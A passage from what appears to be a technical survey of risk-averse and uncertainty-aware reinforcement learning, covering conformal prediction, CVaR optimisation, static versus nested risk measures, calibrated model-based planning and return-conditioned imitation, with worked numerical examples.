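After 100,000 training episodes, the agent reached a fidelity of about 80% and slightly overestimated it. Bukov then added noise to the starting state and replaced each action at random with a probability of 1 in 120. An agent trained under these conditions reached about 71%. An agent trained without this noise but tested with it reached about the same fidelity, but expected a higher one. Judging by the 80% and 71% figures, its estimate appears to have been roughly nine percentage points too high. Comparing the two agents' scores would not have revealed this error, because both performed about equally well.

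Mao and colleagues found a much larger effect in the part of their system that classifies images as safe or unsafe. For the racing car, it labelled 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe on normal images, but 53% on predicted images that differed strongly from its training data. Adapting the network to the new images, without new labels, reduced the 53% to 7%.

### Correcting intervals with held-out returns

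*Conformal prediction* corrects an interval using the errors of earlier predictions. The evaluator keeps some episodes out of training, calculates the distance between the predicted and actual return in each, and finds the distance that 90% of these errors stay within. Each new interval extends that far on either side of the prediction. If the new and held-out episodes are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the intervals will contain at least 90% of new returns on average, however poor the critic is.

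The repairable drone that estimates its crash rate at 5% instead of 10% predicts a return of 1,280 over a hundred flights, and its 90% interval covers only 32% of returns. With plenty of held-out runs, conformal prediction widens the interval to 1,280 ± 216, or 1,064 to 1,496, which covers about 93% of returns. But it doesn't correct the crash estimate, and the new interval is twice as wide as the correct one and extends past 1,400, the highest possible return.

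An agent that runs indefinitely never has a finished return to compare with a prediction. Gan and colleagues use k steps of observed rewards and fill in the rest with a random draw G̃ from the critic's own distribution:

$$\tilde G^{(k)}(s_t) = \sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h r_{t+h} + \gamma^k\,\tilde G(s_{t+k})$$

They then sample the held-out data so that its states resemble those in the test and, if the policy has changed, its actions resemble those the new policy would take. In both artificial tests, this brought coverage close to 90%, although the intervals got wider as k increased.

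Their theorem puts a floor under the coverage with unlimited held-out data. For a 90% interval, the coverage is at least

$$0.90 \;-\; \text{sampling-weight error} \;-\; \sqrt{2L\,\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\bar W]}$$

L is the highest density of any state's return distribution, and W̄ is the distance between the learned and true distributions in the worst state. If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, L is about 0.2. With an expected distance of 0.1, γ = 0.8 and perfect sampling weights, the guaranteed coverage is then only 72% at k = 1 and 79% at k = 5, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

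The theorem also requires continuous returns, and the drone's 50-day season shows how the method can fail without them. The critic predicts 700. With k = 5, 95% of the held-out stretches contain no crash in the five observed days, and the critic fills in the remaining days without crashes. Over 90% of the calculated errors are therefore zero, so the 90% interval is 700 ± 0, which covers only 61% of seasons. Using complete seasons would give 700 ± 614 and cover 91%. Conformal prediction can't correct for a hazard the critic misses if the critic supplies most of the outcomes used for the correction.

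### Calibrating a quantile network during training

Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, build calibration into the training of a network called CEQR-DQN. It starts from DQN with quantile outputs and trains them with a *quantile Huber loss*, a smoothed version of the rule described earlier. The method then adds another loss that compares each quantile with its intended level:

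$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{coverage} + \lambda\,\text{width}$$

If only 80% of the targets in a batch lie below the predicted 95% quantile, the coverage term penalises the distance to the targets above it, which pulls the quantile up. If 99% lie below, the term penalises the distance to those targets instead, which pulls the quantile down. The width term keeps the quantiles close together so that the network can't achieve coverage just by spreading them out. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms.

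The network also estimates knowledge uncertainty and a 90% range for its training targets. To choose an action, the agent draws a random value for each candidate, with more variation where knowledge uncertainty is high. It can also subtract a penalty for chance uncertainty to avoid risky actions.

Stutts and colleagues tested CEQR-DQN on five simplified Atari games, with 25 runs of 2.5 million frames each, against an earlier agent that also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. CEQR-DQN's highest episode score was better in four games, including Breakout (4,481 against 2,457), and slightly worse in Freeway (65 against 69). These scores don't measure coverage. The researchers also turned off a setting that randomly repeats the agent's last action 10% of the time, partly because it interfered with calibration, so the test left out some of the randomness the method is meant to handle.

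The method depends on new data resembling the training data, and Stutts and colleagues accept that the coverage guarantee may not hold in reinforcement learning. The bootstrapped targets are another problem. In the 50-day season, a network's intervals could cover all of its own targets and still miss the crash, because the targets don't reflect crashes on later days. An evaluator could detect this only by comparing the intervals with finished returns.

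### Estimating losses beyond the data

*Extreme value theory* estimates rare losses from the pattern of more common ones. The designer picks a high threshold u and fits a curve, the *generalized Pareto distribution*, to the amounts by which losses exceed it. Under broad conditions, this curve approximates the excesses of many different distributions once the threshold is high enough. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, with a higher ξ meaning that very large losses are more common. The CVaR over the worst fraction α of outcomes, stated as a loss, is then approximately

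$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right], \qquad s=\frac{P(\text{loss}>u)}{\alpha}$$

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, estimate ξ as ½(1 − mean²/variance) and σ as mean × (1 − ξ), using the mean and variance of the excesses, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold. Suppose 100 of an agent's 2,000 simulated runs have losses above a threshold of 100, and the excesses average 20 with a standard deviation of 25. Then ξ = 0.18 and σ = 16.4. For the worst 0.1% of outcomes, s = 5%/0.1% = 50 and the estimated average loss is about 234. Only two runs fall in that worst 0.1%, but the estimate uses all 100 above the threshold. It is sensitive to the spread of the excesses, and a standard deviation of 30 would raise it to about 261.

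An earlier version of the method had to change each policy parameter separately to see how the estimate responded, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin calculate the effect of all the parameters at once and train the policy to lower the estimate. At each update, the algorithm tests 20 thresholds between the 80th and 99th percentiles of losses. If none gives an acceptable fit, it uses the ordinary average of the worst sampled outcomes.

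In the first test, on a problem with a known best policy, the method came within about 0.01 of the right value for both parameters after 100 updates. The losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution by design, so the method's main assumption was true. With the ordinary estimate, the parameters followed a similar path.

The harder test was hedging a financial option. The agent trades a share over 63 days to offset what it may owe on the option, and a rare upward jump in the share price can cause a large loss. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained one policy with extreme value estimates and another with ordinary ones, both to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. On 100,000 new price paths, the two performed almost identically. They then simulated 3,000 paths on which the option payoff was in its top 0.1%:

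| Hedging loss | Ordinary estimate | Extreme value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Mean, extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage on extreme paths is large, but Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that it doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the two methods reached similar averages for the worst 0.1% of losses after about 20 passes through the data, although the extreme value method got there faster and more steadily. The advantage on extreme paths persisted when they raised the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000, which suggests that it doesn't come only from a shortage of rare losses. The hedging test measures how well the policies perform, not whether the estimated tail losses match the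 realised ones.

The method assumes that losses above the threshold follow the fitted curve into the region of interest. Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that passing a goodness-of-fit test doesn't prove this. The assumption is most doubtful when the worst losses have a different cause from the moderate ones. If the drone's recorded losses all come from headwinds that slow it down, a curve fitted to the slowest days can't be used to estimate the loss from a crash. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's way of estimating the curve also requires ξ to be below one half, so that the excesses have a finite variance.

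## Choosing by the worst outcomes over many steps

Better estimates of bad outcomes make an agent more careful only if they affect its choices. One way to ensure this is to train the policy to raise its CVaR, the average return in its worst episodes, instead of its overall average. This is straightforward for a single decision, but over many steps, an agent that learns only from its worst episodes may never discover a good strategy, and a plan that looked cautious at the start may look reckless halfway through.

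### Learning from the worst episodes

*Policy gradient* methods run a batch of episodes and then adjust the policy so that actions from high-return episodes become more likely. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version for CVaR. The agent runs N episodes, finds the return q at the edge of the worst fraction α, and drops every episode above it. It then moves the policy's parameters θ a small step in the direction

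$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q}(R_i-q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and the gradient of log π points towards parameters that make the chosen action more likely. The factor Rᵢ − q is never positive, so the update only discourages actions. Suppose the agent runs ten episodes with α = 0.3, and the three worst returns are −40, −10 and 0, so q is 0. The update discourages the actions in the worst episode four times as strongly as those in the next, and the term for the third is zero. Other actions become more likely only because the probabilities in each state must sum to one.

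Training only on the worst fraction α of episodes wastes most of the data. Designers often set α between 0.01 and 0.05, so the agent learns nothing from 95% to 99% of its episodes and needs roughly 1/α times as many as an agent trained on the average outcome.

The other drawback is what Greenberg and colleagues call *blindness to success*. In their example, an agent in a maze earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step, up to a maximum of 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in one episode out of five, a guard takes a random number of points, 32 on average. The average loss to the guard is therefore 6.4 points per trip, and the short route still has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of trips through the zone, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the longer route has the better CVaR.

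An agent trained on CVaR may never learn the longer route. At one stage of training, 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, so they all had the same low return. Every episode in the worst 5% then had a return equal to the cutoff q, so Rᵢ − q was zero and the policy stopped changing. If an episode happened to find the longer route, the algorithm discarded that episode because its return was above the cutoff.

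Greenberg and colleagues prove that this trap is hard to escape. If a fraction β of episodes tie for the lowest return, and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is about one in 80 million. Ties are common when rewards are discrete. For example, an agent that scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and fails 30% of the time, gets almost no training signal at α = 0.05, because the worst 5% of its episodes are all failures and all score 0.

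### Hard conditions and good strategies

An episode can go badly because of bad luck or bad choices. Greenberg and colleagues want the agent to train on unlucky conditions while still seeing strategies that succeed. Their algorithm, CeSoR, starts with ordinary training on the average (α = 1) and gradually lowers α to the intended level. By the time the agent ignores its good episodes, it should already have learned how to reach the target.

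CeSoR also learns which conditions lead to bad returns and samples them more often. In the maze, it can make the guard appear more often. It then weights each episode to correct for the change. If the guard appears in 60% of training episodes instead of 20%, a guarded episode counts for a third and an unguarded one counts double. Without these weights, the agent would train as if guards were three times as common as they are. If the algorithm could sample exactly from the worst fraction α, the variance of the update would fall by a factor of at least 1/α, which makes up for the discarded episodes. The method requires the designer to control some of the conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

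In the maze, CeSoR learned the longer route, which standard CVaR training failed to learn. In a driving task, the agent trained on average return had an accident and the standard CVaR agent kept too far from the car ahead, while CeSoR kept a smaller but safe distance. In a third task, renting servers for a changing number of users, CeSoR handled a sudden peak that overwhelmed the agent trained on the average, and it paid for fewer servers than the standard CVaR agent. CeSoR also learned faster than standard CVaR training and achieved both a higher CVaR and a higher mean, so some of the caution that standard training produces is a result of poor learning.

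*Return Capping* offers a later alternative that uses every episode. It replaces any return above a cap c with c itself. The reason this works is that Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR can also take the form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_c\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\min(Z,c)] - \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)c\Big\}$$

With the cap c fixed, the agent only has to maximise the average capped return. The right cap is the value at risk of the best policy, which the designer doesn't know in advance. A cap that is too low can cause blindness to success. If wandering in the maze returns −32, reaching the target still scores higher under a cap of −10, but all episodes score the same under a cap of −32.

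### Two coin tosses and an abandoned plan

Even with unlimited data, a designer must decide whether to apply CVaR to the total return or at every step. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin twice, winning or losing 1 each time, and judges the game by the average of its worst half of outcomes. The total is −2 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2 and +2 with probability 1/4. The worst half contains all of the −2s and half of the zeros, so the CVaR of the total, called *static* CVaR, is −1.

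*Nested* CVaR starts from the last toss and works backwards. The worst half of the last toss is −1. Adding this to each result of the first toss gives −2 or 0, and the worst half of those is −2. The gap between static and nested CVaR widens with more tosses. Over 100 tosses, static CVaR is about −8 and nested CVaR is −100, although the agent would lose every toss only once in about 10³⁰ games.

Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, summarises the trade-off. Static measures are easy to interpret but can make an agent's choices inconsistent over time. Nested measures are consistent and have a Bellman equation, but it is hard to say what their values mean. For nested CVaR the equation is

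$$V(s)=\max_a\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Gagne and Dayan (2021) show in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* how the inconsistency arises. At the start, an agent with α = 0.1 can choose an option that gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state B. At B it can go right and get 0 for certain, or go left and get 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. If it plans to go right, the worst tenth of its outcomes are all 0. If it plans to go left, they average (0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 2)/0.1 = 0.7, so it chooses that plan.

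If the agent reaches B and applies α = 0.1 again to what remains, the worst tenth for going left is −2, compared with 0 for going right. It therefore abandons its plan to go left, although the probabilities were correct and it has learned nothing it hadn't allowed for. This can leave it worse off. If it could have taken a certain 0.5 at the start, it would have turned that down for a plan worth 0.7, then ended up following one worth 0.

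Nested CVaR avoids the reversal, but it can make an agent far too cautious. Gagne and Dayan add a further chain of unlikely events after B, ending in a loss of 5. At the start, the probability of this loss is about 1 in 10,000. But each event in the chain has a 10% chance, so an agent using nested CVaR at α = 0.1 evaluates the option as if every event were certain. The agent then prefers a certain loss of 4 to an option with an average payoff of about 1.8.

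Designers can soften this by nesting a different measure. Delage uses *expectiles*, which an agent can learn with a small change to Q-learning. The agent weights errors by τ when a result is worse than expected and by 1 − τ when it is better. With τ = 0.9, a day on the drone's ridge is worth 2 instead of 11.6. In small problems, the estimates converge to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action and its step sizes shrink suitably. Nesting still adds caution, but less. At τ = 0.9, the two tosses are worth −1.6 if the agent applies the measure at each step and about −1.33 if the agent applies it to the total.

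### Keeping a running total

An agent can maximise static CVaR without abandoning its plan if it tracks its total reward so far. For a fixed threshold c, maximising CVaR means minimising the expected shortfall, the average amount by which the final total falls below c. The shortfall depends on earlier rewards, so the agent's state must include the running total. With that added, the problem is an ordinary decision problem with a single reward at the end.

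In Gagne and Dayan's example, c = 1 gives the right answer. At B, going left falls short of c by 3 one time in ten, or 0.3 on average, while going right always falls short by 1. The agent therefore goes left, as planned. If it had already earned 1 and kept the same c, going right would be better because it would leave no shortfall. Two agents at B with the same odds can therefore be right to act differently if they have earned different amounts.

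This solution is correct but expensive. The running total can take any value, so the agent has many more states to learn about, and the designer also has to search for the best c. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, their decomposition of CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(Z\mid s')$$

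The multipliers ξ, which must average 1 and cannot exceed 1/α, shift probability towards bad next states. At B, the multiplier is 10 and the risk level rises from 0.1 to 1. The agent then judges each action at B by its plain average, which is 0.7 for going left and 0 for going right, and it keeps to its plan. Bad luck makes this agent less cautious because it already counted B among its worst cases when it made the plan.

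### The error in the shortcut

The decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues also used it to find the best policy, by choosing the best action separately at each risk level. Many later methods built on this procedure before *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that it can fail. In the paper's counterexample, the procedure estimates a CVaR of 100 and picks an action whose true CVaR is 0.

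In a smaller example of the problem, an agent with α = 0.5 has an even chance of reaching state X, which always gives a reward of 10, or state Y. At Y, a safe action gives 9, and a gamble gives 14 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4. If the agent always chooses the safe action at Y, the worst half of its outcomes averages 9. If it always gambles, the worst half averages (0.125 × 4 + 0.375 × 10)/0.5 = 8.5.

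Chow's procedure gives 9.5, which neither action can achieve. It searches for the worst way to divide the risk between X and Y, but it changes the agent's action at Y during the search, using the safe action when the risk level at Y is below 0.5 and the gamble when it is above 0.5. The lowest value occurs at 0.5, where both actions are worth 9, so the overall value is (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5. A real agent has to choose one action at Y, and the worst case then depends on that action. Because the two actions tie at 0.5, the procedure may also choose the gamble, which is the worse action.

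*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* proves that the procedure's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the agent look safer than it is. An error occurs when no single assignment of risk levels is consistent with both the step-by-step calculation and the true worst cases. The paper also constructs a problem in which no single policy that tracks the risk level is best for every starting α, whatever algorithm the designer uses. It advises training a separate policy for each starting α.

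### Risk-averse agents in grid worlds

Researchers often test these methods in small grids, where they can see the route an agent takes. Gagne and Dayan's grid has a goal worth 3 off its right edge, an exit worth −2 off its left edge and a lava pit worth −15 along the bottom. Each move can push the agent downwards, and moving right is twice as likely to do so as moving left. The table shows how the agent behaves at α = 0.18.

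| How the agent applies CVaR | At the start | After slipping down |
|---|---|---|
| To the total, keeping to its original plan | Heads for the goal | Still heads for the goal |
| Afresh at each step, to what remains | Heads for the goal | Turns back and quits |
| Nested | Quits | Quits |

At much higher or lower values of α, the three agents behave more alike. All three know the same slip probabilities, so their different routes at α = 0.18 do not come from different beliefs about the odds. If the goal is the CVaR of the whole trip, it is prudent to keep heading right even next to the lava, although an observer who saw only that move would probably call it reckless.

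*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent for CVaR by adding an opponent that can make harmful random events more likely. The opponent has a budget for the whole episode, and multiplying an event's probability by some factor divides the remaining budget by that factor. With a budget of 1/α, the agent's best policy against the best opponent is also the best policy for CVaR. In the paper's lava grid, the agent makes a random move 10% of the time. If all four directions are equally likely, a slip into adjacent lava has a probability of 2.5%. At α = 0.04, the budget is 25, so the opponent can raise this to 62.5%, but it then can't raise any probabilities at later steps.

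Godbout and colleagues kept the natural slip rate at 10% and trained agents at α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01. Lowering α let the opponent make slips more likely, and the agents took routes further from the lava. The opponent learned to reduce slips in safe areas, so it regained some of its budget to use near the goal. The routes were close to the computed optimum at α = 0.04 and slightly too cautious at α = 1 and α = 0.01. A few runs still went wrong after five million steps. Godbout and colleagues suspect that an agent that rarely reaches the goal early in training learns only to avoid the lava, a problem that resembles blindness to success.

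They computed the optimal routes with Chow's method, and the same work was the basis for Gagne and Dayan's calculation for the agent that keeps to its plan. Both papers predate the counterexample. The error may not affect these grids, but the match with the "optimal" routes is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

A risk-averse objective can also produce strange behaviour when an agent solves it perfectly. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, penalise unpredictable rewards at each step. The objective, without discounting, is

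$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i (r_i-\bar r_i)^2\Big]$$

where r̄ᵢ is the average reward at step i among episodes that have lasted that long, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. This worked well for selling a large shareholding over a fixed five days. Cacciamani and colleagues then tried a grid where each step costs 1, the goal pays 35, obstacles cost 35, and 8% of moves are random. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or an obstacle, or after 35 steps, so its length depends on chance.

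The most risk-averse agents headed straight for an obstacle, although the researchers had expected greater risk aversion to produce longer routes around the obstacles. Wandering safely for 35 steps would also lose 35, with some risk of a worse result, so an immediate loss of 35 was more predictable. Moderately risk-averse agents still took the dangerous narrow corridor, then wasted two moves just before the goal. The shortest route takes four steps, but random moves disrupt it in roughly a quarter of episodes, which makes the reward at step 4 hard to predict. By waiting until step 6, an agent collects the reward of 35 at a more predictable time.

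Because the penalty treats good surprises like bad ones, Cacciamani and colleagues tried versions that penalise large gains less. Some of these agents took longer, safer routes, but others still made pointless moves. Miscalibration can't explain the results, because the researchers solved the inner decision problem exactly, with known probabilities. They also report that a neural-network method has difficulty finding these odd improvements, so an agent trained that way could look more sensible only because it optimises its objective less well.

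### Agents that never stop learning

All of these tests end, but an agent that runs indefinitely may also face changes in its task, surroundings or the level of caution its designer wants. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that such an agent needs a risk measure it can calculate with limited memory and that keeps responding to new observations. A static measure of the total return up to step N can't do both. If N is finite, nothing after step N affects the measure, and if N is infinite, the agent would need unlimited memory.

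Their objection to nested measures is less convincing. They argue that consistency over time prevents new observations from changing which of two options looks riskier. But their formal condition requires only that if one option looks at least as good as the other in every situation that could arise tomorrow, it also looks at least as good today. Ordinary expected value meets this condition, and new observations can still change how it ranks the options. The drone's ridge averages 11.6 and the valley 10, but on a day the drone knows to be windy, the ridge averages only 3.9 and the ranking reverses. Nested measures can still be hard to use in practice, because they depend on every future step and the agent may not be able to foresee how its world will change.

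Rojas and Lee propose *ergodic risk measures*, which an agent can calculate accurately from a finite window of recent experience and which don't enforce consistency over time. Their main example is the long-run average of the CVaR of each step's reward:

$$\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\sum_{n=1}^{h}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[R_n]$$

They tested it on a task with two states, a red world and a blue world, with different reward distributions. In one experiment, they moved α from near 1 to near 0 during training, and the agent correctly switched from the blue world to the red one. In another, they changed the reward distributions over time, and the agent kept finding the state with the better CVaR. These results show that the agent can adapt in a very small problem, but they don't test how it handles rare hazards. A short window will often contain no example of a rare hazard, while a long one makes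 the agent slower to notice that conditions have changed.

The measure also ignores how gains and losses offset each other across steps. For an endless series of fair tosses at α = 0.5, it gives −1 per toss, just as nested CVaR does, although the actual average will almost certainly approach 0. It can't account for ruin either. The theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that its policy always settles into the same set of recurring states. If a crash permanently destroys the drone, the first assumption fails. Under the second, a drone that keeps flying the ridge eventually settles into the destroyed state, and the long-run average doesn't depend on how long it survived. Rojas and Lee connect their approach to the growth objectives that suit compounding wealth, but averaging the CVaR of each reward doesn't make an agent protect its ability to keep operating.

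## Learned models and trajectory imitation in a random world

A *model-based* agent learns what tends to happen after each action, simulates possible plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. It can choose badly if its model understates how much outcomes vary. Other agents learn from past records which actions came before a given return, and repeat those actions when an operator asks for that return. This approach can fail if those actions produced the return only through luck.

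### Small errors in long plans

A model takes a state and an action and gives probabilities for the next state. To judge a plan of 50 steps, the agent applies the model 50 times, each time starting from the state it has just predicted. An error that is hard to notice in one step can therefore change which plan the agent chooses. The drone's daily crash risk on the ridge is 1%, which gives a 39% chance of a crash over the 50-day season. A model that puts the daily risk at 0.2% predicts a 9.5% chance.

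Overconfidence about ordinary variation has a similar effect. Suppose the wind pushes the drone sideways by a random distance each minute, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres, but the model has learned a standard deviation of 1 metre. After 25 minutes, the true standard deviation of the drone's sideways position is 10 metres, but the model predicts 5. If a no-fly zone begins 15 metres to one side, the drone has a 6.7% chance of ending up inside it, while the model predicts 0.13%. As with the ten mountain routes, comparing many options makes the chosen one look even safer than it is.

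### Recalibrating the model

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a correction in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After each round of experience, the agent sets part of its data aside, trains the model on the rest, and uses the held-out part to check the model's quantiles. In the wind example, the model's 5% quantile is a push of −1.6 metres, but 21% of real pushes fall below that. If F(x) is the model's probability of an outcome of x or less, the corrected probability is

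$$F_{\text{new}}(x) = R(F(x)), \qquad R(p) \approx \text{share of held-out outcomes } x' \text{ with } F(x') \le p$$

R is a rising curve, smooth or stepped, that the agent fits to the held-out data. In this example it maps 0.05 to 0.21, and the corrected 5% quantile moves to −3.3 metres, which is right for a standard deviation of 2. The agent then plans with the corrected model, gathers more data and repeats the process.

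Recalibration gave strong results in 2019. One test used sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. The agent planned orders five days ahead for the 100 best-selling items, and lost a point for each unit that spoiled and each unit of demand it couldn't meet. Recalibration reduced the total loss from 20,506 to 16,793, or 18% (the paper's text gives 14%). Without it, the agent wasted very little but ordered too cautiously, and its unmet demand was 5.4% of units shipped, compared with 2.8% after recalibration. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the leading earlier method needed. In a pole-balancing task, recalibration narrowed the model's predictions mainly in the early rounds, and the recalibrated and original models later became almost equivalent.

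Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy, averaged over the states that policy visits in the long run. This guarantee is limited because it covers only an average. Suppose half of the drone's recorded flights took the ridge, with a 10% crash rate, and half took the valley, with no crashes. A model that gives every flight a 5% crash risk is calibrated on this record but, like the base-rate forecaster, doesn't distinguish the two routes. The planner therefore always chooses the ridge, which has the higher reward, and the drone crashes twice as often as predicted. Recalibrating again would raise the risk estimate for the ridge, but a crash may destroy the drone before that happens.

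Calibrated single steps don't guarantee a calibrated plan if the model's state leaves something out. Suppose the wind blows the same way for the whole flight. A model that predicts each minute's push with the right standard deviation of 2 metres, but treats the pushes as independent, predicts a spread of 10 metres after 25 minutes, when the true spread is 50. The method also corrects each part of the state separately, so it can't fix a model that gives the wrong probability of strong wind and a low battery occurring together. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that correcting the parts jointly would require approximations.

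### Why MuZero-style training can remove chance from the model

A model can be useful for planning without predicting every detail of the next state. MuZero, a program that plans in board and video games with a model it learns, trains the model to predict a next state with the same value as the one that really follows. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that when a model is stochastic (it samples its predictions at random), losses of this kind are *uncalibrated*, meaning that a wrong model can achieve a lower loss than the correct one. The term describes the loss, but training on such a loss can also lead to badly calibrated probabilities.

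The simplest version of the loss is the squared difference between V(x̂), the value of a next state x̂ that the model samples, and V(x′), the value of the real next state x′. Because the two samples are independent, the average loss is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat x)]-\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[V(\hat x)] + \mathrm{Var}[V(x')]$$

The model can't change the last term, but it can lower the middle one by making its predictions less variable. Suppose the drone's next state has a value of 14 after a safe flight and −10 after a crash, and the true crash rate is 10%. A correct model also predicts a crash on 10% of flights, but usually not on the ones that crash. Prediction and outcome therefore disagree on 18% of flights, and each disagreement gives a loss of 24², for an average loss of 103.7. A model that never predicts a crash is wrong on only 10% of flights, for an average loss of 57.6.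 Training thus pushes the predicted crash rate to zero, just as scoring forecasts by their absolute error does.

The remedy is to subtract the model's own variance. An agent usually can't return to exactly the same real state for a second outcome, but it can sample its model as often as it likes. With k samples, at least two, and V̄ as the average of their values, the corrected loss is

$$\big(\bar V - V(x')\big)^2 - \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(V(\hat x_i)-\bar V\big)^2$$

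(The paper prints k in place of k(k − 1), which gives the same result only for k = 2.) For the drone, the average of this loss is lowest at a predicted crash rate of exactly 10%. But the correction only ensures that the average value is right. If there were also a possible next state worth 11.6, a model that always predicted that state would have the same average loss and would never predict the crash.

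MuZero also uses this loss to train the value estimates, which causes an error even when the model is perfect. A day on the ridge is worth 3.9 if it is windy and 13.5 if it is calm. The model may sample a windy day when the real day is calm, and the loss then pulls the value of windy days towards the calm result. Since the sampled weather is independent of the real weather, the values of windy and calm days both end up at 11.6, and the agent can no longer use them to decide when to avoid the ridge. Subtracting the variance doesn't fully solve this, because it again corrects only the average. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the values with an ordinary value update.

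Most programs like MuZero avoid the variance term by using a deterministic model, which always predicts the same next state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, such a model can still give the right expected value in a random world. For the drone, the model would need to predict a state with a value of 11.6. This prediction is enough to maximise average return, but an agent that cares about its worst outcomes couldn't use it to estimate the chance of a crash or calculate CVaR.

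The researchers tested the losses on 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems, with transitions that ranged from nearly deterministic to almost completely random. They kept the policy fixed and limited the models' capacity, then measured the error in predicted values. The corrected loss for model training reliably gave the lowest error except in the nearly deterministic problems, where the correction made no difference. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in those problems, because the models started out with highly random predictions. Correcting it helped, but it still had trouble when the environment was only slightly random.

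On harder control tasks, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training for a simulated humanoid but had less effect for a simulated dog. The best results for the humanoid came from deterministic models. The simulators are also deterministic, so the small problems are better evidence about random environments.

### Asking for a good result

The *Decision Transformer* is a neural network of the kind behind language models, but it learns from recorded episodes instead of text. At each step it receives the return still to come, the state and the earlier steps, and learns to predict the action the recorded agent took. To use it, an operator sets a target return. The network outputs an action, the system subtracts the resulting reward from the target, and the process repeats. According to Rawat, a much smaller network that conditions on return in the same way matches it on most standard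 robot tasks, so the requested return seems to matter more than the architecture.

Trajectory imitation is appealing because training needs only ordinary prediction, with no bootstrapping and so no inflated value estimates to pass backwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one drawback. If one recorded trip has a good first half and another has a good second half, a value-based method can combine the good halves, but imitation may struggle because the combined trip never occurred.

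Chance causes a more basic problem. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, and a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise −10, for an average of −4. The record contains 500 safe episodes, which all return 5, and 500 gambles, of which about 150 return 10 and about 350 return −10. An operator who wants the best result asks the agent for a return of 10. Every recorded 10 came from a gamble, so the agent always gambles and loses 4 on average, although the safe action would have returned 5 every time.

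A million episodes would contain about 150,000 returns of 10, and all of them would still come from gambles. The network learns

$$P(\text{action}\mid \text{return}) \propto P(\text{action})\,P(\text{return}\mid\text{action})$$

which is 1 for the gamble at a return of 10. This is the correct answer to the question of how past episodes with that return began, so the network can be perfectly calibrated. But the operator needs to know what will follow the gamble, and the 350 losses have no effect on the answer because they have a different return. More data only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. If the operator asked for 5, the agent would always play safe. In a real task, though, the operator usually doesn't know in advance which returns an agent can earn reliably.

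### Grouping episodes by what the agent controlled

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed this failure in a game with one safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When an agent chose at random, two thirds of the episodes that paid 1 came from the safe action and one third from this gamble. An agent that copies those episodes when the operator asks for 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time, and earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average.

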